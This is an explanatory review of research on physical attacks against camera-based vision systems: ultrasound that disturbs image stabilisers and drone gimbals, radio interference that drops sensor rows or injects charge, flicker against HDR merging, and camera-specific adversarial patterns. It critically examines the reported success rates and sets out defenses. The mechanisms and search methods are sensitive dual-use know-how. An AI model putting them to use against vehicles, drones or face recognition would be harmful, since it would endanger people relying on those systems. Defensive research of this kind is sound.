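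The effect varied greatly across the eight camera platforms tested. Compared with steady light of the same kind, the pulses severely darkened half the frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and a third on a Wyze security camera. The Wyze camera's own low-visibility response came on in all ten trials with the pulses, but never with steady or randomly timed light.

In a test with a stationary driver-assistance device, 23 per cent of frames were severely darkened around a traffic cone, and the display stopped showing the planned path. Domeke and colleagues measured the camera's images and this display but did not test a classifier, and they don't say which part of the driving software failed.

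Their proposed defence compares the exposures before merging and discards any that don't match the others. In a night-time test with three exposures, it found the corrupted one in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The typical brightness error fell from 60 to 13 per cent. They ran it in their own merging program because the software in commercial cameras is closed.

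## Sound that disturbs image stabilisation

Sound can blur a picture by disturbing the motion sensor that many cameras use to cancel shake, even though the image sensor doesn't respond to sound. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues used ultrasound to give a phone's motion sensors false readings. The phone corrected for movement that hadn't happened, and the resulting blur made an object detector miss cars and people or find ones that weren't there.

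### From sound to a false movement

A phone has two kinds of motion sensor, both tiny mechanical devices on a chip. An accelerometer measures changes in speed, and a gyroscope measures rotation. Each contains a small mass on springs. When the phone moves, the mass shifts, and the sensor converts the shift into an electrical reading.

The mass has a natural frequency at which small, regular pushes build up into a large motion. Sound close to that frequency makes the mass vibrate strongly even if the phone is lying on a table. The vibration is much faster than the shaking of a hand, but because the sensor reads the position of the mass only at intervals, its readings can show a slow or even constant movement. Similarly, a wheel in a film seems to turn slowly or stand still if it turns almost exactly once per frame. Ji and colleagues relied on earlier experiments that had used this effect to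 control a motion sensor's output for several seconds at a time.

The stabiliser then shifts the lens, the image sensor or the digital picture in the opposite direction to the false movement. This correction blurs the picture even if the camera is still. If the camera is moving, the stabiliser still cancels the real movement, so only the false correction causes blur. Everyday noise has little effect because it doesn't make the mass resonate. When Ji and colleagues played speech and white noise at the phone as loudly as the attack signal, the readings hardly changed.

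### Three kinds of blur

Ji and colleagues considered four false readings: acceleration sideways, up or down, and towards or away from the scene, and rotation about the direction in which the camera points. These produce three kinds of blur. For a point in the picture, the length of the smear is

linear: f × a × T² / (2u)

radial: r × a × T² / (2u)

rotational: r × ω × T

where a is the false acceleration, ω is the false rotation in radians per second, T is the exposure time, u is the distance to the object, f is the focal length expressed in pixels, and r is the point's distance from the centre in pixels. Linear blur smears all objects at the same distance equally in one direction. Radial blur stretches the picture towards or away from its centre, and rotational blur smears it along circles.

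If the gyroscope gives a false reading of 1 radian per second during a 1/60-second exposure, the picture turns by 1/60 of a radian, or about one degree. A point 500 pixels from the centre is smeared over 500/60, or about 8 pixels, and a point 100 pixels out over less than 2.

The same exposure gives much less linear blur. With a false acceleration of 10 metres per second squared (roughly that of gravity), a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an object 10 metres away, the formula gives a smear of about 0.14 pixels. The formula assumes that the false movement starts from rest at each exposure, so a stabiliser that accumulates acceleration for longer could shift the picture further. Rotation still looks like the easier way to blur distant objects. Ji and colleagues left out false rotations to the side and up or down, which would bring parts of the scene from outside the frame into the picture.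 *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) later used those rotations, which would smear the whole picture by about 17 pixels in the same example.

At an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, the 8-pixel smear shrinks to half a pixel. Acoustic blur should therefore be strongest in dim light, when cameras use long exposures.

Each pixel in the blurred picture is the average of the scene pixels that passed over it during the exposure. If a sharp edge goes from a brightness of 40 to 200, an 8-pixel smear across it turns the jump into a ramp with steps of 20. In early trials with the detector YOLOv3, slight linear blur lowered the confidence for one car from 0.997 to 0.919, and medium blur made the detector miss it. Slight blur also made YOLOv3 falsely detect a person, with a confidence of 0.902, in a part of a street scene where it had previously found nothing. Heavy rotational blur made it label another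 car as a person.

### Searching for a harmful blur

In this black-box attack, the attacker can see the detector's boxes, labels and confidence scores but not its weights, and can study a camera of the same model. The search adjusts only the four false readings.

Ji and colleagues defined a separate score for each of three goals:

- To hide an object, the program lowers the detector's confidence in the object's box and label until it drops below the threshold for reporting it.
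- To create an object, it raises the confidence in a chosen label at a place that overlaps as little as possible with existing boxes.
- To alter an object, it raises the confidence in a wrong label while keeping the box on the original object.

Each score also includes a penalty for heavy blur, which requires stronger sound.

Without the weights, the program can't calculate a gradient, so it uses Bayesian optimisation. It tries some settings, then estimates the score for other settings and how uncertain each estimate is. It next tries a setting whose estimate is promising or very uncertain, updates the estimates and repeats. This works well with four numbers but would be impractical for choosing the value of every pixel.

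### Simulation and a phone in a moving car

For the simulation, Ji and colleagues blurred 200 street scenes from BDD100K and 200 from KITTI. They tested five detectors: YOLOv3, YOLOv4, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and Apollo's detector. For the real test, they placed a speaker about 10 centimetres from a Samsung S20 phone mounted in a car. They drove through a city at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour, recorded 12 five-second videos in four places, and ran Faster R-CNN on the 1,800 frames.

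The usual summary compares simulated success rates of 100, 87.9 and 95.1 per cent for hiding, creating and altering with 98.3, 43.7 and 43.1 per cent on the phone. On these figures, hiding survives the move to a real camera and the other two goals lose about half their success. But the task also changed. The simulated 87.9 per cent counts the creation of any of six kinds of road object, and the 95.1 per cent counts any change from a road object to something else, or the reverse. On the phone, each attack had to produce one particular label, such as "truck". The simulation included that harder task as well, and averaging its published results for the four academic detectors gives a fairer comparison, in per cent:

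| Goal | Simulated, any suitable label | Simulated, one chosen label | Phone, one chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating | 87.9 | 32.3 | 43.7 |
| Altering | 95.1 | 27.7 | 43.1 |

Most of the apparent loss therefore comes from asking for one label instead of several. This doesn't show that real blur works better than simulated blur. The simulation averaged over every chosen label, including very hard ones. For example, the attack created a stop sign in only 0.5 to 16.5 per cent of pictures, depending on the detector and dataset. Each rate in the phone test comes from a single five-second video with one goal, and the rates varied widely. The attack turned a car into a bus in 81.4 per cent of frames, but a traffic light into a person in only 15.0 per cent.

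Hiding an object is easier than creating or altering one because almost any strong enough blur breaks up its outline. The actual blur can therefore differ from the planned one with little effect on the attack. Creating or altering an object takes a particular blur, and a small error in its direction or strength can produce the wrong label or no object at all.

The real blur is bound to differ somewhat from the calculated one. Ji and colleagues took a clear picture of the scene, calculated a blur for it and only then recorded the video, by which time the car had moved. They also assumed that the stabiliser moves exactly opposite to the false movement, while real stabilisers are more complicated. Zhu and colleagues found that the gyroscope's horizontal and vertical axes resonate at the same frequency, so an attacker can't control them separately. They also found that the sound can drift out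 of step with the sensor's sampling, which changes the blur from frame to frame.

Even hiding may be less reliable than 98.3 per cent suggests. As a comparison for a different attack, Zhu and colleagues filmed an ordinary stop sign while playing similar sound at the camera. In the best stretch of 150 consecutive frames, the blur hid the sign in only five (3.3 per cent). This attack was weaker because they had not searched for a blur that would hide the sign, but the result suggests that an attacker needs either a carefully chosen blur or a very strong one.

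Zhu and colleagues' attack combines the sound with a printed patch. The patch fools the model only when a certain blur distorts it, so it can stay at the roadside without affecting other cars. The attack worked from up to about 6 metres with an array of ultrasound emitters. Unlike Ji and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues also tested pure image classifiers. In simulation, the blurred patch made eight ImageNet classifiers output a chosen label in 85.7 per cent of cases on average, but the rates for Inception v3 ranged from 0.04 per cent for "trolleybus" to over 99 per cent for "traffic light". Much of the effect comes from the patch, so these figures don't show how blur alone affects a classifier.

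Ji and colleagues did not attack the built-in cameras of a self-driving car, and write that it is unclear which current products are at risk. The journal version, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2023), extended the attack to two programs that detect lane markings.

Ji and colleagues also proposed the name AMpLe for attacks that inject "physics into Adversarial Machine Learning". These attacks combine a hardware weakness, here a motion sensor that responds to sound, with a model's sensitivity to unusual pictures. They expected similar attacks to use light, radio waves, magnetic fields or heat. Several of the light attacks already described fit this definition, but a random crack doesn't.

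### Sound that shakes the camera itself

Sound can also affect cameras without a stabiliser. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary webcam at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They used low-frequency sound, most of it audible, which travels further than ultrasound and bends around obstacles more easily. The sound physically shakes parts of the camera rather than causing a false motion reading. The researchers think it most likely shakes the autofocus lens, which is light and can move freely along its axis.

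The webcam filmed 100 everyday photographs on a monitor for three seconds at each sound frequency. The researchers then ran the detector YOLO11 on the videos. In two narrow frequency bands, the detection rate dropped by nearly 10 per cent and average confidence by more than 7 per cent. In some frames, the detector also labelled a traffic light as a person or detected a person on an empty stretch of road.

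The researchers fixed the webcam rigidly to the speaker, so the speaker shook the camera directly. The experiment shows that vibration at certain frequencies harms detection, but not that sound travelling through the air would shake a camera on a wall or car enough to do the same. Their detection rate is the share of reported boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. An object that gets no box doesn't lower this rate, so the drop could understate the harm. They tested only one camera model and did not search for a sound that would cause a particular error.

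### Turning a drone's camera

Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the view steady. False gyroscope readings can make the gimbal swing the whole camera round. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used this to attack a tracker, a program that follows one chosen object from frame to frame, and made a drone follow the wrong person.

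Trackers rely on objects moving little between frames. Some predict where the object will be next and choose the nearest detection. Others compare appearance, but only within a limited area around the last known position. If the camera turns suddenly, the target jumps away from its expected position in the image, and another person nearby can appear close to that position. The tracker may then follow that person instead.

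Sound could turn the camera at up to 2.35 radians per second on one of the two gimbals that Li and colleagues measured. At 30 frames per second, that is 0.078 radians, or 4.5 degrees, between frames. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object near the centre would jump by about 78 pixels. At 60 frames per second it would jump half as much, and in simulation the attack was less effective at the higher frame rate.

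The attacker first learns how an identical gimbal responds to sound. During the attack, a program follows the drone and both people with its own sensors, runs a substitute tracker and updates the planned camera movement four times a second. The false reading caused by the sound tends to swing back and forth, so the program adjusts the sound to keep the camera turning mostly one way.

These are the shares of trials in which the tracker switched to the wrong person or vehicle, and in which it either switched or lost its target, in per cent:

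| Test | Switched | Switched or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, five trackers | 75.0 | 93.6 |
| Bench, sound source touching the gimbal | 78 | 98 |
| Bench, speaker about 10 cm away | 84 | 96 |
| In flight, the drone's own tracker | 60 | 80 |

Li and colleagues ran ten bench trials for each tracker in each set-up. Across all physical tests, the rates were 79.1 and 95.5 per cent. In flight, the drone hovered at about 5 metres with the sound source attached to its gimbal. The attack worked on a closed commercial tracker, but the attacker needed physical access to the drone beforehand. The tests involved only two people at a time, and picking out one person in a crowd remains unsolved.

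In simulation, trackers that compare appearance switched targets more often than those that rely on movement. Li and colleagues suggest that once the true target has left the search area, recognising people helps the tracker lock on to the other person instead of drifting into the background. Strong simulated wind made the tracker SORT lose its target in 75 per cent of runs but never made it switch. No tracker switched in more than 17.6 per cent of runs in wind, so the attack does far more than shake the camera at random.

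### Blur against trackers that remember

Newer trackers follow many people at once and carry a learned record of each person from one frame to the next. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for sound-induced blur to corrupt these records. The attack was white-box and entirely simulated, but they limited the blur to what earlier experiments had measured on real phones.

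Ji and colleagues modelled a steady false movement, which smears an object fairly evenly. Bouzidi and colleagues later modelled a lens that swings back and forth during the exposure. The lens slows down at each end of its swing and spends a third of the time in the outer 13 per cent of its path, so an edge appears twice, with a fainter smear in between. This looks more like a double exposure than ordinary motion blur.

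They measured the damage with HOTA, a score that combines how well a tracker detects people and how well it keeps their identities consistent. Blurring three frames at a time lowered the score of the tracker MOTR from 55.06 to 36.17 on crowded scenes and from 58.63 to 45.09 on less crowded ones. Four other trackers generally lost less, usually 5 to 9 points. In the crowded scenes, MOTR's detection score fell by less than 7 points, while its identity score fell by 36. MOTR still found most of the people it had found without the blur but no longer matched them to their earlier records. In one example, it had not recovered the original identities 15 frames after the blur.

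A real attacker would find this hard to repeat, because the search requires the tracker's weights and the current picture and takes far longer than the gap between two frames. Bouzidi and colleagues did not test the blur on a physical camera.

### Damping, filtering and checking the motion sensor

Manufacturers can surround the motion sensor with sound-absorbing material such as foam or fine metal fabric, but Li and colleagues point out that this adds weight and cost and that very loud sound may still get through. A filter in the sensor's circuit could remove fast vibrations before they turn into slow false readings. Sampling at irregular moments would also help, because a steady vibration could no longer stay synchronised with the readings. Both changes require a different sensor, so they suit new cameras better than existing ones. Ji and colleagues also suggest a microphone that warns of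 suspicious ultrasound.

A shorter exposure is a cheaper precaution. According to the blur formulas, halving the exposure halves rotational blur and cuts linear and radial blur to a quarter. But it also darkens the picture, and long exposures are one of the defences against flickering light, so no single exposure setting protects against both sound and flicker.

Defenders could repair the blurred picture in software or train the detector on blurred examples. Zhu and colleagues tested compression, added noise and several other ways of cleaning up the picture against their blur-triggered patch. Strong cleaning stopped some attacks but also made the detector worse on ordinary pictures. A program could instead compare each frame's sharpness with that of the previous frame and give less weight to detections in a suddenly blurred frame. Using radar or another sensor alongside the camera would also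 make the attack harder.

Li and colleagues think a promising defence is to compare the images with the motion readings. Software can estimate how a camera is turning from the way the scene shifts between frames. This estimate normally agrees with the gyroscope but diverges from it during an acoustic attack. The check needs no new hardware, but an attacker might fool both measurements, and heavy blur could make the visual estimate unreliable. If the check raises an alarm, a drone could hover, land or limit how fast its gimbal turns. Limiting the gimbal's speed reduced the attack's success in simulation, but it would also make fast-moving targets harder to follow.

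## Radio interference that drops rows of the image

Radio interference can corrupt an image after it is captured, on the short cable that carries the raw image from the sensor to the image processor. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) showed that losing a single row of pixels on this cable can turn a large part of the picture purple. The resulting stripes made detectors miss objects, mislabel them or report ones that weren't there.

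### Purple stripes that appeared by accident

For almost a decade, owners of webcams, phones and Raspberry Pi cameras had complained online about horizontal purple stripes in their pictures. The stripes looked a little like those that flickering light causes in rolling-shutter cameras, but the scenes had no unusual light. Some users suspected electrical interference.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced the stripes with bursts of interference near a small camera module. They then disturbed three points on the hardware one at a time, shielding the other two, and the stripes appeared only when they disturbed the cable.

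The cable sends each bit as a voltage difference between two wires, which protects it from interference that shifts both wires equally. In the experiments, the interference shifted the two wires by different amounts, and some bits arrived wrong.

The camera sends each row of pixels as a separate packet with a check code that reveals transmission errors. When the Raspberry Pi's receiver finds errors it can't correct, it discards the whole row and writes the next good row into the same place in memory. Raw files recorded during the attack were smaller than normal, which confirmed that rows were missing. The error check detects the corrupted rows, but the image signal processor (ISP) still processes the shortened image as if it were complete.

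### Reading the colours one row out

In a Bayer pattern, rows of blue and green filters alternate with rows of green and red ones. The ISP works out which colour a reading belongs to from its position alone. Suppose that interference destroys rows 2 and 5 of a small picture:

| Position in memory | Colours the ISP assumes | Row stored there | Colours actually measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
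| 1 | B G B G | 1 | B G B G | Correct |
| 2 | G R G R | 3 | B G B G | Wrong |
| 3 | B G B G | 4 | G R G R | Wrong |
| 4 | G R G R | 6 | G R G R | Correct |
| 5 | B G B G | 7 | B G B G | Correct |

Losing row 2 moves every later row up by one place, so blue readings count as green, and green readings count as red or blue. Losing row 5 moves the rest up again and restores the correct colours. The rows between the two lost rows form the stripe. Losing two neighbouring rows causes no colour change, because the pattern repeats every two rows.

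Inside the stripe, green readings are used as the red and blue values, and the average of the red and blue readings is used as the green value. Ignoring the ISP's later corrections, a leaf with red, green and blue values of (60, 160, 40) becomes about (160, 50, 160), which is purple. A red surface of (200, 40, 40) becomes (40, 120, 40), a dark green, while a neutral grey stays grey because its three values are equal. Most stripes look purple because green readings are usually the highest.

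An attacker who destroys only two rows can therefore recolour hundreds of rows between them.

Lost rows also leave the picture too short. The Raspberry Pi doesn't clear the memory between frames, so the bottom of the picture holds a few rows of an earlier frame. If the signal that marks the end of a frame is lost too, rows from the next frame can fill the gap. The join becomes obvious when many rows are lost. Jiang and colleagues kept the interference brief to avoid this, so that the stripe was the main change.

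### What one stripe did to detectors

Data moving along the cable gives off a weak magnetic field, which a nearby attacker can use to tell when each frame begins. The attacker can then time the interference to control where a stripe starts and ends. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the camera model and can study a similar camera, but never sees the victim's pictures.

They produced stripes on all eight camera systems they tried: three development kits, two dashcams, a home security camera, a door-entry system with face recognition, and a phone. The last five were in their sealed cases. In the main tests, the greatest working distance ranged from 1.5 centimetres for the door-entry system to 8.2 centimetres for one of the kits, and was 1.8 centimetres for the phone. The often-quoted range of 30 centimetres comes from a separate test with a directional antenna and a bare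 camera module.

To measure the effect on detectors, they displayed 100 street scenes from BDD100K on a monitor and photographed them with three of the cameras. Each attack put one stripe into the picture, at varying heights and widths. A second test used 100 pictures of people, three other cameras and two programs that find faces. These are the success rates, in per cent, averaged over the cameras:

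| Model | Any success | Hid something | Created something | Altered a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 82.7 | 69.4 | 41.4 | 16.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 85.7 | 69.4 | 50.9 | 23.4 |
| YOLOv5 | 93.4 | 78.5 | 67.4 | 28.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.5 | 91.5 | 80.4 | 42.4 |
| Facenet (faces) | 80.4 | 64.7 | 15.7 | – |
| RetinaFace (faces) | 76.3 | 62.1 | 14.3 | – |

The paper's highest reported success rates are 98.5 per cent for objects and 80.4 per cent for faces. A picture counted as a success if at least one object or face vanished or appeared, or if at least one object changed its label. This is a lenient test because street scenes usually contain several objects. Jiang and colleagues also don't report how often two undisturbed photographs of the same scene gave different results, which would show how many of the changes the stripe caused.

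The attack was untargeted, so the attacker could not choose which object vanished. In a small demonstration, the researchers attached a portable device to the back of a dashcam in a car. Faster R-CNN then missed cars, detected a train that wasn't there and labelled one car as a boat, but the paper gives no success rate for this test.

They also made a first attempt at targeted attacks. A program simulated stripes on a recorded picture and used Bayesian optimisation to search for the position, width and number of stripes that would cause a chosen error. Three examples worked on a real camera, producing a missed truck, a falsely detected person, and a traffic light that Faster R-CNN detected as a stop sign. A real attacker would need the camera's current picture, a fast search and precise timing. Even in the laboratory, the camera's changing exposure altered the colours of the real stripes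 enough to change some results.

### Interference that adds light instead of losing rows

Radio interference affects another type of sensor quite differently. In the CMOS sensors that most cameras now use, each pixel has its own measuring circuit. A charge-coupled device (CCD), which is still common in scientific and industrial cameras, moves the charges from all its pixels along a shared path to a single measuring circuit. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, used interference to add charge on this path:

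brightness = gain × (charge from light + charge from interference)

With a gain of 2, a pixel that receives 40 from light and 30 from interference reads 140 instead of 80. Interference can't remove charge, so the attacker can only brighten pixels, and a pixel already at its maximum doesn't change.

Because the charges reach the measuring circuit one at a time, an attacker can vary the brightness from pixel to pixel. Köhler and colleagues made a camera in a dark box output an image of a conference banner that Google's image-recognition service could read. They couldn't control the banner's position or colours because they couldn't synchronise the interference with the camera.

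They then tested a practical task, reading barcodes on a cardboard box. At one camera setting, random interference cut the share of frames with a readable barcode from above 99 per cent to 1 per cent, although the noise was barely noticeable. The interference brightens the dark bars, which reduces the contrast that the barcode program relies on. The attack had less effect at longer exposures. Barcode reading is a much simpler task than image classification, so the result mainly shows how much the interference can change the image.

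Two CMOS cameras showed no such effect. This doesn't conflict with GlitchHiker, which corrupts digital data on the cable rather than adding charge inside the sensor. Köhler and colleagues had left open whether other kinds of interference could affect CMOS cameras.

Interference can also produce translucent red, green and blue bands without dropping any rows, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed on a CMOS sensor in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*. They think the interference probably acts on the pixels directly, but have not yet worked out how.

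### Face matchers and an unmodified phone

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, tested seven face matchers. They displayed the faces of 50 people on a laptop screen and filmed each for eight seconds with the front camera of an ordinary Samsung phone, once normally and once with a wire loop around the phone emitting interference. The interference added faint vertical bars that changed colour. They attribute the bars to disturbed timing in the sensor's readout, not to lost rows.

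A face matcher accepts a pair of pictures if their similarity passes a threshold. The researchers set three thresholds for each matcher, at which it would wrongly accept 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent of pairs showing different people. They then measured false non-matches, the share of pairs of the same person that the matcher rejects. The results are in per cent, with the clean figure before the arrow and the attacked figure after it:

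| Matcher | 0.1% threshold | 1% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2 → 7.58 | 7.2 → 7.3 | 3.9 → 6.4 |
| SFace | 6.1 → 8.12 | 7.2 → 7.9 | 6.1 → 7.3 |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0 → 8.4 | 7.6 → 7.1 | 6.2 → 7.1 |
| buffalo_l | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| antelopev2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| VeriLook | 0 → 22.0 | – | – |
| DINOv3 | 0.66 → 100 | 0.06 → 98.3 | 0.03 → 73.2 |

VeriLook, a commercial product, can't be set to the two looser thresholds. The researchers conclude that the attack succeeded against five of the seven matchers, but only VeriLook and DINOv3 show a clear effect. The changes for VGG-Face, SFace and GhostFaceNet are at most 2.5 points, while their figures under attack have standard deviations of 16 to 20 points. Some of their clean figures also rise at looser thresholds, which shouldn't happen with the same pictures.

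The 100 per cent figure applies only to DINOv3. Meta trained this model on general pictures, not specifically faces, so its failure is weak evidence about the matchers in phones and door locks. VeriLook's result is more worrying. It failed on 11 of the 50 people, rejecting every frame for each of them.

The researchers report that both pictures in each same-person pair came from a single clip. A phone would normally compare a new, disturbed picture with a clean stored one, so its error rate could be quite different.

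Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report how often a matcher accepted an attacked face as somebody else. For VGG-Face, the rate reached 96 per cent at the loosest threshold, which accepts one in twenty pairs of strangers even without interference. If the program compared each face with the 49 others and the comparisons were independent, about 92 per cent of undisturbed faces would match at least one stranger. The interference may therefore not have caused most of the false matches on attacked faces.

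The researchers recommend models trained with ArcFace, a method that pushes pictures of different people far apart in the model's internal representation. Both unaffected matchers were trained with it, but so was GhostFaceNet, which was affected. The researchers attribute this to GhostFaceNet's size, since it has 0.82 million weights and the other two have 25 and 65 million. With only seven matchers, the effect of the training method is hard to separate from that of size.

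### Simulating lost rows

Collecting each attacked picture takes about 96 seconds. *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that simulates one in half a second. The program deletes chosen rows from a raw image, adds rows at the bottom to restore its height and then reconstructs the colours in the normal way.

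To check the program, Zhang and colleagues photographed 100 pictures on a monitor with and without real interference. They subtracted the clean raw image from the attacked one to find the missing rows, then deleted the same rows in the simulation. Structural similarity between the simulated and real raw images averaged about 0.9, the same as between two clean photographs of one scene. It fell to about 0.5 when the program deleted random rows instead. After colour reconstruction, the simulated pictures scored 0.80 against the real ones, compared with 0.87 for two clean photographs and 0.67 for the random version.

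Simulated and real stripes also lowered the scores of 11 detectors by similar amounts. Statistical tests found no significant difference, but several results were fairly close to the usual cut-off, and with so few detectors the tests could miss a moderate difference. The simulation copies a known fault convincingly, but it can't predict which rows a given burst of interference will destroy.

The researchers then added between 1 and 20 stripes at random positions to public test pictures, after using another program to convert them back into approximate raw images. These are the least and most affected models for each task, on a scale from 0 to 1:

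| Task | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy) | Inception v3: 0.68 → 0.57 | ResNet-50: 0.71 → 0.49 |
| Face matching (accuracy) | AdaFace: 0.87 → 0.81 | FaceNet: 0.45 → 0.35 |
| Distance estimation (structural similarity) | Depth Anything: 0.94 → 0.94 | BTS: 0.93 → 0.91 |
| Detection (average precision) | YOLOv8: 0.70 → 0.57 | Mask R-CNN: 0.69 → 0.34 |
| Outlining objects (average precision) | RTMDet: 0.60 → 0.54 | Mask R-CNN: 0.53 → 0.25 |

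The first line of the table gives the effect on pure classifiers, which the other interference studies did not test. The third classifier, a vision transformer, fell from 0.70 to 0.55. All three still labelled about half or more of the pictures correctly, whereas two of the three detectors lost half their score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that detectors are affected more because they must also locate each object. The stripes were random faults, so the table doesn't show what an attacker could do by searching for the most harmful rows.

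Their review of earlier studies also covers vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Published attack success rates ranged from 0.8 to 84 per cent for these models and from 5.3 to 99.3 per cent for object detection, so the outcome depends heavily on the model and the test.

### Models that interference barely affected

Interference affected one object detector much less than two others in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The team took 94 pairs of photographs from a bridge over a street, one normal and one with interference in each pair. They tuned the three detectors on the normal photographs and tested them on both kinds. With interference, average precision fell from 90.3 to 88.4 per cent for Co-DETR, a transformer, from 68.0 to 31.1 per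 cent for YOLOv8, and from 67.6 to 50.5 per cent for Faster R-CNN.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Co-DETR's result to its transformer design. That can't be the whole explanation, because DETR, an earlier transformer detector, fell from 0.63 to 0.31 in the simulation study. The reported success rates also match fractions of all 94 pairs, which suggests that the researchers tested the detectors on the same street views they had used for tuning. Co-DETR may have memorized where the objects were. Without tuning, its score on the street photographs fell from 31.6 to 26.8 per cent.

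In the rainbow-band experiment, the share of YOLOv8's boxes that were right rose from 73.6 to 81.0 per cent, but the share of real objects it found fell from 75.0 to 55.5 per cent, and its average precision also fell. The detector reported fewer objects, so the higher share of correct boxes is of little use to a car. Some cracks raised average precision, which is harder to explain. Faster R-CNN found almost as many objects with the bands as without, 73.5 per cent compared with 74.2.

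Depth Anything's unchanged score should also be read with caution, because Zhang and colleagues scored the distance estimates only where the dataset had true distances, and they warn that this may hide some of the damage.

### Shielding, error handling and training

Metal shielding around the cable is the obvious protection, but Jiang and colleagues found that the shielding in the cameras they bought was weaker than expected. Interference can also enter through the openings a camera needs for light and cables.

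They also urge manufacturers to follow the industry's recommended procedures for handling transmission errors. The colour shift happens only because later rows move into the lost row's place. If the receiver left that place empty, the colours below would stay correct and the ISP would only need to fill in that row, much as it already does for dead pixels.

Adversarial training could help with cameras already in use. In the simulation study, Zhang and colleagues tuned three detectors on 700 pictures with synthetic stripes and tested them on 300 others. The scores below are average precision, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

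| Detector | Clean, untuned | Striped, untuned | Striped, tuned on clean pictures | Striped, tuned on striped pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| YOLOX | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Training on stripes recovered about a fifth to a third of the performance each detector had lost. For Faster R-CNN, tuning on ordinary pictures also produced about half of that gain. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how the tuned detectors performed on clean pictures, or whether the gain carries over to real interference.

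### Watching pixels that should stay dark

Many sensors have a few columns of pixels at the edge that an opaque layer shields from light. The ISP uses them to measure the sensor's reading in darkness. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pixels to detect attacks. The shielded pixels' readings don't depend on the scene, so a sudden change points to interference.

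In the experiments, the standard deviation of the dark readings averaged 1.5 normally and 40.4 under attack. The program raises an alarm when the standard deviation exceeds a threshold set for each sensor. To avoid the alarm, an attacker has to keep the disturbance small in every affected row. If each row had a 90 per cent chance of passing unnoticed and the rows were independent, all 50 rows of a 50-row attack would pass only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

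The detector's ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 99.6 per cent on the best of four sensors and 98.0 per cent on the worst. Equal error rates ranged from 0.9 to 4.2 per cent. The check took about 0.14 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, fast enough to run on every frame.

The sensor with the best ROC-AUC has an error rate of 2.7 per cent, which still means nearly one false alarm a second at 30 frames per second. Zhang and colleagues propose requiring several suspicious frames before the alarm sounds. They calculate that an attacker would have practically no chance of evading detection for 30 frames in a row, but this assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, and interference that stays below the threshold in one frame will probably stay below it in the next.

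Manufacturers rarely let users read the shielded pixels, so the researchers simulated them by covering part of each sensor with opaque material. They expect real shielded pixels to behave the same way, and report that a leading sensor maker has confirmed that the method could be built into its products. They ran the tests in a laboratory, at limited power and at distances of up to 20 centimetres. At 20 centimetres, the interference caused no visible stripes and no measurable change in the shielded pixels.

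The method also depends on interference disturbing rows that still arrive. When a row is discarded, its shielded pixels are lost too, so an attack that only destroyed rows on the cable and left the others untouched might go undetected. All four sensors were CMOS, and Zhang and colleagues note that CCD sensors would need separate tests because interference affects their pixels one by one.

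## Patterns that fool only one camera's image processor

In the radio attacks, the image signal processor (ISP) worked normally on damaged data. An attacker can also exploit the ISP without damaging anything, because each ISP model changes small patterns differently. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, CVPR 2021) describes patterns that made an image classifier give a chosen wrong label on images from one camera, but usually left its answer unchanged on images from other cameras.

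### How the same scene becomes different pixels

Many physical attacks rely on the camera to largely preserve the attacker's pattern, but each stage between the scene and the final image can erase, create or amplify a pattern.

Every lens blurs fine detail more than coarse detail, but lenses differ in how fine a pattern they can resolve. Stripes that reach the sensor through one lens may blur into grey through another.

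Demosaicing fills in the two colours that each photodiode didn't measure, and it can create colours that weren't in the scene. Suppose black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, fall on the sensor with the white stripes on the columns that have blue and green filters. All the blue photodiodes then read full brightness, all the red ones read zero, and the green ones are split evenly between the two. Simple averaging turns the stripes blue. An image processor that suppresses false colours might show something closer to grey.

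Noise reduction tends to remove faint patterns and keep strong ones. A bilateral filter, for example, averages each pixel with its neighbours, giving more weight to those of similar brightness. It may smooth away a ripple of 3 brightness levels but keep one of 40 as if it were an edge. The cut-off depends on the filter's settings.

Sharpening increases the difference between a pixel and its surroundings. If the image signal processor (ISP) adds the whole difference again, a pixel with a value of 104 among neighbours of 100 becomes 108, and the pattern doubles in strength.

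The tone curve brightens dark areas more than light ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical curve raises each value to the power 1/2.2. Adding 0.01 to a dark pixel with a value of 0.01 therefore raises its value in the finished picture by 0.046, while adding 0.01 to a pixel with a value of 0.50 raises it by only 0.007.

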